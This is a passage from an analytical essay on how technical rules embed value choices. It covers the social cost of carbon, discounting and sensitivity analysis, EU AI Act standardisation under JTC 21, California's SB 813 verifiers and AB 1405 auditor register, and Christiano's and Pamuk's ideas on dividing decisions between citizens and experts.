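EPA's 2023 estimate had the most thorough review. The agency published a draft, took comments on it and hired outside reviewers, and EPA (2023) answered the reviewers' points one by one. Scholars could also use journals to press for changes, as *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2023) did while the draft was open. EPA (2024) described the new central figure as more than three times the interim one.

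But few people were able to take part. According to Resources for the Future, a research institute, its expert Richard Newell co-chaired the National Academies panel with Maureen Cropper. EPA then used the institute's population and income forecasts, one of its damage models and a method of Newell's for setting ρ and η. Cropper, one of the reviewers, called the report "a huge advance". The institute's public comment, *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, endorsed how EPA had used the institute's model. This is not evidence of bias, since few people can do such work and EPA also used two damage models from other groups. Still, none of these participants represented the people who would pay higher fuel bills or live with the floods.

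### Deleting the number

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the interagency group again. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government would no longer keep a uniform estimate and that the occasions for using one would be "few to none". He said agencies should consider emissions only as far as a statute requires and, even then, count only effects in the United States unless they need to analyse effects elsewhere. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

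Clark also told agencies that if an appeals court holds that a statute requires a dollar figure, they should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to apply a court's reasoning beyond the case it decided. The guidance states that it gives nobody a right to sue.

He justified the change by listing eight uncertainties, from the link between emissions and damage to the appropriate discount rate. He argued that a highly uncertain dollar figure misleads the public when officials weigh it against concrete costs. This is a serious point, since the 2010 estimates ran from $5 to $65 and most readers remembered only $21. But agencies still add up the costs of a rule in dollars, so leaving emissions without a price counts them as zero, the one value the court ruled out in 2008. A wide range would convey the uncertainty better. The discount rate also differs from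 the other uncertainties, because research cannot settle how much a person's birth date should matter.

The reasoning has spread to other harms. Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* (January 2026) that the agency had stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates gave "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson said that EPA still considered the health effects. Joseph Goffman, who ran its air office under Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range, as it had before.

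While the figure existed, the explicit discount rate helped critics a great deal by giving them something precise to attack. GAO could name the two assumptions that the government had changed and, by comparing the figures at the same 3 per cent rate, show how much difference leaving out damage abroad had made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress complained that the method broke federal guidance and others that it underestimated the benefits of cutting emissions. Because the method was public, Resources for the Future could also do the work that the government had dropped in 2017. EPA then used that work, and GAO found California, Minnesota and New York using figures based largely on the group's.

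The same explicitness made the number easy to remove. Biden and Trump each acted on it on their first day in office, in 2021 and 2025. Voters had elected them, and a government that can't change its predecessor's value choices is hardly democratic. Trump also stated one of his own value choices openly in his order, which aimed to "prioritize the interests of the American people". But each president could act alone because the figure rested on executive orders and guidance. Trump's objection that it had no foundation in legislation was fair. If Congress had set by law how agencies must choose the rate, changing it would have taken a public vote in Congress. But such a law might also have held the rate at 3 per cent long after interest rates fell.

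Removing the figure also makes the policy harder to question. When the figure was $7, critics could ask why it left out damage in Bangladesh. Now they must first produce a figure of their own. In February 2026 EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for its vehicle emission standards. EPA estimates that dropping the standards will save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over 25 years. Few groups that oppose a rule can pay for such modelling. In October, Zycher (2026) reported in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration would also rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production, and he expected lawsuits to follow. EPA had apparently prepared its 2023 estimates for that rule.

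### Varying the assumptions

Clark's argument from uncertainty is strongest against a single number. The usual response is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a result under other defensible assumptions to see which ones affect it most. Publishing the social cost of carbon at three discount rates is a simple version, and anyone could see how the rate changed the figure. EPA's estimates were $120, $190 and $340 a ton at discount rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 per cent.

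Changing one assumption at a time can mislead, however, because some assumptions amplify each other's effects. Under Stern's values, $1 million of harm in 100 years counts as $249,000. Doubling η to 2 lowers this to $70,000, and raising growth to 2 per cent lowers it to $125,000. Someone who tested each change separately would conclude that the harm counts for at least $70,000. But making both changes together lowers it to $18,000, because η multiplies growth in the formula.

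EPA therefore varied its factual assumptions jointly, using a Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random combination of population, growth, emissions and climate response, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The discount rate in each run depends on that run's economic growth. If the economy does badly, the rate is low and damage counts for more, since it falls on poorer people. In some simulated years consumption shrinks and the rate turns negative, so a later harm counts for more than an earlier one. The 2010 group had used constant rates, which discounted harm equally whether the economy stagnated or prospered.

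EPA averaged the results of its three damage models but kept the results for its three starting discount rates separate. Keeping the rates separate seems right, because averaging across them would settle an ethical disagreement without anyone noticing.

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, thinks varying the inputs is too narrow a check on a model that guides policy. In 2013 he and his colleagues proposed "sensitivity auditing", which also examines how people use the model. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks whether the model addresses the right question, and checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty to suit a conclusion. An auditor of the social cost of carbon could ask why uncertainty justified a range in 2010 but no figure in 2025, and whether the $190 figure is more precise than three quite different damage models can support.

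Similar methods exist for AI. In 2024, Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern applied "multiverse analysis", a method from psychology, to a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Developers make many small decisions when they build and test such a model, such as which records to exclude or how to group people. The researchers listed the options for each decision, ran every combination (six decisions with three options each would produce 729) and measured fairness each time. They found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on the evaluation, so a dishonest developer could search for one that made a discriminatory model look fair. A regulator who saw all the results would notice that the developer had published an unusual one. Amsterdam's officials, who had to choose among several measures of wrongful flags, could have used the same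 method to show the Participation Council the effect of each choice.

All these calculations vary only what the model contains. EPA lists what its models leave out, including most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and sudden shifts once the climate passes a tipping point. It acknowledges that leaving these effects out values them at zero. Ten thousand random runs would all omit tipping points, so the spread of results could look reassuringly narrow. Likewise, a sensitivity analysis of the imaginary grid's blackout limit would leave out districts if the model had no variable for them. Auditors can ask about such gaps, but they can't test them numerically until somebody extends the model.

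A model's end date can also leave out harm. The three models behind the 2010 estimate stopped by default in 2200, 2595 and 3000, and the group ran them all to 2300. The choice of end date mattered most to people who shared Stern's views, because with his original η of 1, over 90 per cent of the expected damage comes after 2200.

### How long a guarantee lasts

Safety guarantees for AI also need an end date, and a designer can make a guarantee look stronger by choosing an earlier one. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)ⁿ correction for a faulty world model, an error probability (ε) of 0.001 per step leaves 90 per cent assurance over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to Stern's ρ of 0.1 per cent a year. If ρ is treated as a yearly risk of catastrophe, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century.

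Suppose the grid controller takes one step an hour. A guarantee for 100 steps covers about four days, and one for 1,000 steps covers six weeks. If the controller drains the hydroelectric reservoirs in October to save money and this causes a blackout in January, neither guarantee would cover it, even if the world model predicted the blackout perfectly. A guarantee long enough to reach January would ensure only about an 11 per cent chance of safety.

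Discounting gives later harms less weight, whereas a time span counts every harm in full up to its last step and ignores any after that, as the British liver score does with years of life after the fifth. The formula gives a minimum chance of staying safe, so the true chance may be higher. It may be lower if ε grows, which is plausible because the model describes people and equipment less accurately as they change over the months.

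A sensitivity analysis is easy here because the formula already includes the time span. A regulator could require the developer to state the assurance for four days, six weeks and a year, and to name whoever chose the span used in the advertisement. For a year, the minimum would be under 0.02 per cent. The regulator could then ask how often someone should check the model against the real grid and how long the controller may run between checks.

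## Who sets the technical detail of AI law: European standards committees and California's independent verifiers

A regulator with those figures would still need to decide how much risk to accept. Two recent AI laws leave most of that decision to private organisations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on standards that expert committees write. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, relies on auditors who propose their own methods.

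### From "acceptable" to a number

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety software for the electricity supply, so the imaginary grid controller would be one. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who makes that judgment.

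European product law has left such gaps since 1985, when legislators began to write only "essential requirements" and leave the details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the process for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations, to write a standard. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. After that, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities initially assume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers.

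A company may show compliance another way, but it would have to make the whole case itself, so most will probably follow the standard. For most high-risk systems, including those for electricity, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where the European Parliament has no veto and experts on fundamental rights are scarce. Parliament can object once the Official Journal refers to a standard, but the Commission then decides whether to keep the reference. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman also says that the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, will have to make "broader discretionary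 choices" as well as technical ones.

The most important standard here is the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* links to Article 9. According to BSI, Britain's standards organisation, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The grid controller's developer would therefore choose the 100 MWh limit and the 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, then test the controller against them. As BSI describes the draft, a rival developer that chose 1,000 MWh could comply with the same standard.

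The legislators left the acceptable level of risk to the Commission, which left it to the committee, which has so far left it to the company. There are decent reasons for this. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that the draft covers a broad range of products and services, and no single level of risk could suit both a recruitment tool and a power grid. Medical device makers have worked for years under an international standard, ISO 14971, that also lets them set the acceptable level. But an outside body examines the riskier medical devices before they go on sale, a check the grid controller would not get.

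Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt foresaw this outcome in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Standards bodies could answer the hard ethical questions themselves, but they lack the democratic standing. They could instead record whatever consensus already exists, as one major body has usually done, but this leaves developers to decide where there is no consensus. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that require providers to test, document and publicly report how their systems behave, so that people with the legitimacy to decide have the information they need. For the grid, a provider would have to publish the hours without power that its limit allows in each district, and a regional authority could then reject the limit. The draft's requirement that criteria be objective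 does not ensure this disclosure, because objective criteria can be kept private.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the difficulty worse. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee that wrote "100 MWh" would be interpreting the word "acceptable", but omitting a number would leave room for an arbitrary choice.

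### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the European standards. National standards organisations appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials observe but do not vote or draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot find out whom its members work for.

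The Commission holds no official statistics on members' employers, so it could not settle the matter with figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert. A 2025 questionnaire found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is evidence against the complaint, but it is not decisive, because some of the independents may be consultants, and the complainants had asked for consultants to name their clients.

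The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a good argument against the rule, but not against publishing members' employers, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

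The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in all kinds of standardisation. The consumer body gets about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000. The small-business body leads the working group that is writing the risk-management standard, and the unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. But these roles do not give them a vote. At a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar for committee officers, the unions explained that votes are cast through the national members and that they do not have an expert in each of the 34. They called their formal right to give an opinion "nice to have" but said it had "limited teeth".

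For a long time, reading a standard also cost money, because CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright and their members sell copies. The non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that such standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the commercial interests in keeping them closed.

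The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal refers to it, so drafts, minutes and lists of participants can stay confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. In it, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked to discuss with the Commission whether it could demand more openness. On the Commission's reading, people will be able to read the final standard for free but not the alternatives the committee rejected.

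### What the delay changed

The standards are late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025 and then by August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, according to a timetable from the Council of the EU. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed making the start of those duties depend on the availability of standards and other support, which would have let a private committee's progress determine when an act of parliament applied. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

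One of the main standards, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The risk-management standard is still under consultation. Its May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national members. BSI lets visitors to its website read the draft and comment on it. DIN, Germany's standards organisation, is taking comments until 11 November and sells copies from €173.40, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

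Those comments may come too late to change the first version. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the consultation goes well, they may publish without the usual formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this for the risk management standard, a patients' group that objects this autumn to the missing risk levels could get its answer after companies have started to rely on the standard. The postponement removes much of the reason to hurry, because the first duties will begin more than a year after the German consultation ends.

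Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself where standards are missing or inadequate. Members of the European Parliament could then question the commissioner responsible for the text. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### California's verifiers

CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a procedure for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, for example for a conflict of interest or a failure to follow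 proper standards.

SB 813 does not define acceptable risk. Each applicant to become an independent verification organisation proposes benchmarks, metrics and methods to the agency, which judges whether the applicant is competent. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

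Earlier versions of the bill went further. One from 2025 would have had the Attorney General approve private certifiers whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". A developer with a certified model would have started any injury lawsuit with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, much like Europe's presumption of conformity. The June 2026 version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with seats reserved for AI companies, an academic, workers and civil society. IVOs would have had to check that a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose, the people it affected and the severity of possible harms.

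The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would have to go through public notice and comment, which could allow something close to regulation without the usual safeguards. Citron has the same worry about policy in code, but here it came from the companies that would have to comply. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to appoint some members so that the governor would not control the commission, and the bill's author agreed.

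By September the bill no longer included the commission, its standards or its reserved seats. The agency must still convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". The change addressed the objection about expertise, but it also removed the only place where a workers' representative would have voted on what counts as safe enough.

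The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out further rules for everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. These auditors must register from 2029. They may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months. Individual auditors may not seek a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting these requirements.

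None of this removes the pressure created by letting developers choose their auditor. An IVO that proposed strict metrics might have few clients, even if nobody paid it for a particular result. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

The public will learn more about the auditors than about what their audits find. The agency must publish its criteria and each registered auditor's procedures, apart from trade secrets, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. Every IVO must send the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which it may also redact. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that would require the largest developers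 to undergo a yearly audit and publish a summary of the findings.

Industry associations opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405, while privacy and transparency groups supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said that audits need independent professionals working to clear standards. The register is a step towards such a profession and gives the agency and the legislature a way to hold auditors to account, but neither is required to ask whether an auditor accepted too much risk.

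### How much evidence is enough

By the philosopher Richard Rudner's reasoning, even an IVO that only measures risk has to make value judgments. He argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

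Suppose an IVO tests the grid controller on simulated winters, to show that it breaks the 100 MWh limit in fewer than 1 per cent of them. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the controller would get through n winters without a breach with this probability:

P(no breach in n winters) = 0.99ⁿ

The chance of passing a controller whose risk is right at the limit falls below 5 per cent after 299 winters and below 1 per cent after 459. Statistics can provide these figures, but not determine which chance an IVO should accept before it stops testing. Extra runs are cheap in a simulation, but on real roads or with real patients they cost money and delay something that might save lives.

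Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. On this view, the IVO would report 299 clean winters and leave the verdict to an official. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is correct.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) shows how early such decisions arise. In one of its examples, pathologists studying dioxins, which are toxic by-products of industry, examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones contained tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous, which favours public health over the industry's costs, and leaving them out does the reverse. An official who received only the final probability would not know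 about the borderline slides. Douglas argues that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. By that standard, an IVO may demand more simulated winters because blackouts kill people, but it may not record a breach as a pass because its client needs a certificate.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

If value choices arise even in fine technical detail, the public can't make all of them. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one against another, and that experts and officials should find the means. People can then rule as equals without understanding every technicality. Omidyar Network, a foundation that supported the June version of SB 813, described the bill as a similar division of work, in which the state would set outcomes in the public interest and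 independent experts would verify that AI systems achieve them.

Britain runs its monetary policy this way. The Chancellor of the Exchequer sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a committee of the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should meet it. But the choice of means can also harm people. Raising interest rates hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, and the target includes neither effect. Similarly, cutting off power to the same village every winter is only a means of limiting blackouts, but it harms the people who live there.

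Another objection is that citizens often cannot state an aim precisely until they have seen what they would have to give up for it. "Acceptable risk" became the aim of Article 9 because legislators could agree on it, but they might not have agreed on 100 MWh. Christiano's division requires someone to give experts an aim definite enough to pursue, which neither the AI Act nor SB 813 does.

Citizens also have trouble checking whether experts are serving the aim. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies to AI the economist's model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, such as shareholders who hire a manager. He notes that the arrangement can fail even when both want the same thing, because the agent knows things the principal cannot see or verify. He argues that people should ask whether a system is "aligned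 enough, for whom, and at what cost". One can ask the same about a standards committee. Christiano's later work offers a partial answer, which is that knowledge overlaps. Few voters understand grid engineering, but some journalists, union researchers and parliamentary staff understand enough of it to catch a bad argument and explain it to others. That works only if they can see the argument, and JTC 21's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who made it.

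It seems better to sort questions by their consequences than by whether they contain numbers. A question needs a political answer if the evidence leaves several answers open and the choice among them shifts harm or cost from some people to others. Engineers should decide how to measure unserved energy so that two laboratories get the same result. The public or its representatives should decide how much unserved energy is acceptable and whether each district gets its own limit. The number of simulated winters falls between these two kinds of question, and an IVO could reasonably decide it if it published the number and the reason.

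This test will not sort every question in advance. Customer-hours favour cities, but the unit seemed neutral until someone did the calculation. An expert body therefore needs a way to hand a question back when it turns out to be political.

JTC 21 has published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But Steingrüber and Baum argue against leaving the political questions to such experts alone. Reasonable people and ethical theories disagree too deeply, they say, for any expert to show that a rule is the correct one, so a rule that binds others needs a political justification. They also question the democratic appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, if its members judge independently and do better than chance. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer,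 and a large panel of ethicists could claim the same advantage. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards mixed bodies in which experts and the public share the work.

### What lets an expert body act for the public

Britain's Climate Change Committee has more of the necessary features than either JTC 21 or an IVO, and it has a track record. The Climate Change Act 2008 created it to advise on carbon budgets, which cap the country's emissions over five-year periods. It publishes its advice and the reasons for it. Ministers propose each budget and Parliament approves it. If ministers depart from the level the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress each year, and the government must reply.

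| | JTC 21 | An IVO in California | Climate Change Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A request from the Commission | Designation by a state agency | An Act of Parliament |
| Independence | Companies that must comply may help to draft | The company it assesses may pay it | Ministers appoint the members for fixed terms |
| Published reasons | The final standard, but not the minutes | A summary of its methods | Full advice, and ministers' reasons for departing from it |
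| People who are not technical experts | Four funded interest groups, and public comments | None required | No lay members, but a citizens' panel for its 2025 advice |
| Who can overrule it | The Commission, by refusing to cite the standard | The agency, by removing its designation | Parliament, which sets the budgets |

For 2028 to 2032 the committee advised a cap of 1,765 million tonnes. Ministers legislated for 1,725 million, which looks stricter but leaves out about 40 million tonnes from international shipping. Both figures were public, so anyone could see that the disagreement was about what to count. For the following budget, ministers accepted the committee's advice to count international shipping and aviation. After campaign groups sued, the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

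But ministers have followed the committee's advice on the level of each budget so closely that much of the decision is probably made before it reaches Parliament. In 2019, when the committee advised cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, the House of Commons debated the change for about 90 minutes and approved it without a vote. Even a body with a legal mandate is subject to politics. The Conservative Party, whose MPs had mostly voted for the Act, promised in 2025 to repeal it. But the party would need a majority in Parliament to do so, whereas an American president could disband the interagency group on carbon by signing an order.

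An IVO can't simply copy this model, since it serves paying clients and may be one of many. The Californian agency could take the committee's role by publishing a recommended level of risk for each kind of system, with reasons, and asking the legislature to approve or change it. IVOs would then measure systems against a level that elected officials had chosen, as Omidyar Network said they would under the bill.

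The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would bring the public in earlier. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she argues that expert committees should report their disagreements instead of presenting a consensus, because a consensus hides the choices that went into it. If JTC 21 worked this way, it would publish the standard together with the objections of any members who had wanted it to set risk levels. The committee already includes unions and consumer groups that could write these objections.

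Pamuk also proposes a new version of the "science court", which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested in the 1960s. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to judge disputed facts and leave values to politicians. Pamuk expects disputes to involve both at once, so she would have experts argue the opposing sides before a jury of ordinary citizens, who would question them and reach a verdict on what to do. For the grid, one engineer might defend the 100 MWh limit and another might defend a separate limit for each district. A juror could ask the first engineer why the model left out villages, even without having seen the formula.

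Somebody would still have to choose the question and the experts. People from outside the court would need a right to add questions in case both engineers had left out the villages, much as British transplant committees now give patients a place at their meetings. Some public body would also have to consider the jury's verdict. Under the AI Act, the Commission could do so when it decides whether to cite a standard, but it would not have to explain why it disagreed.
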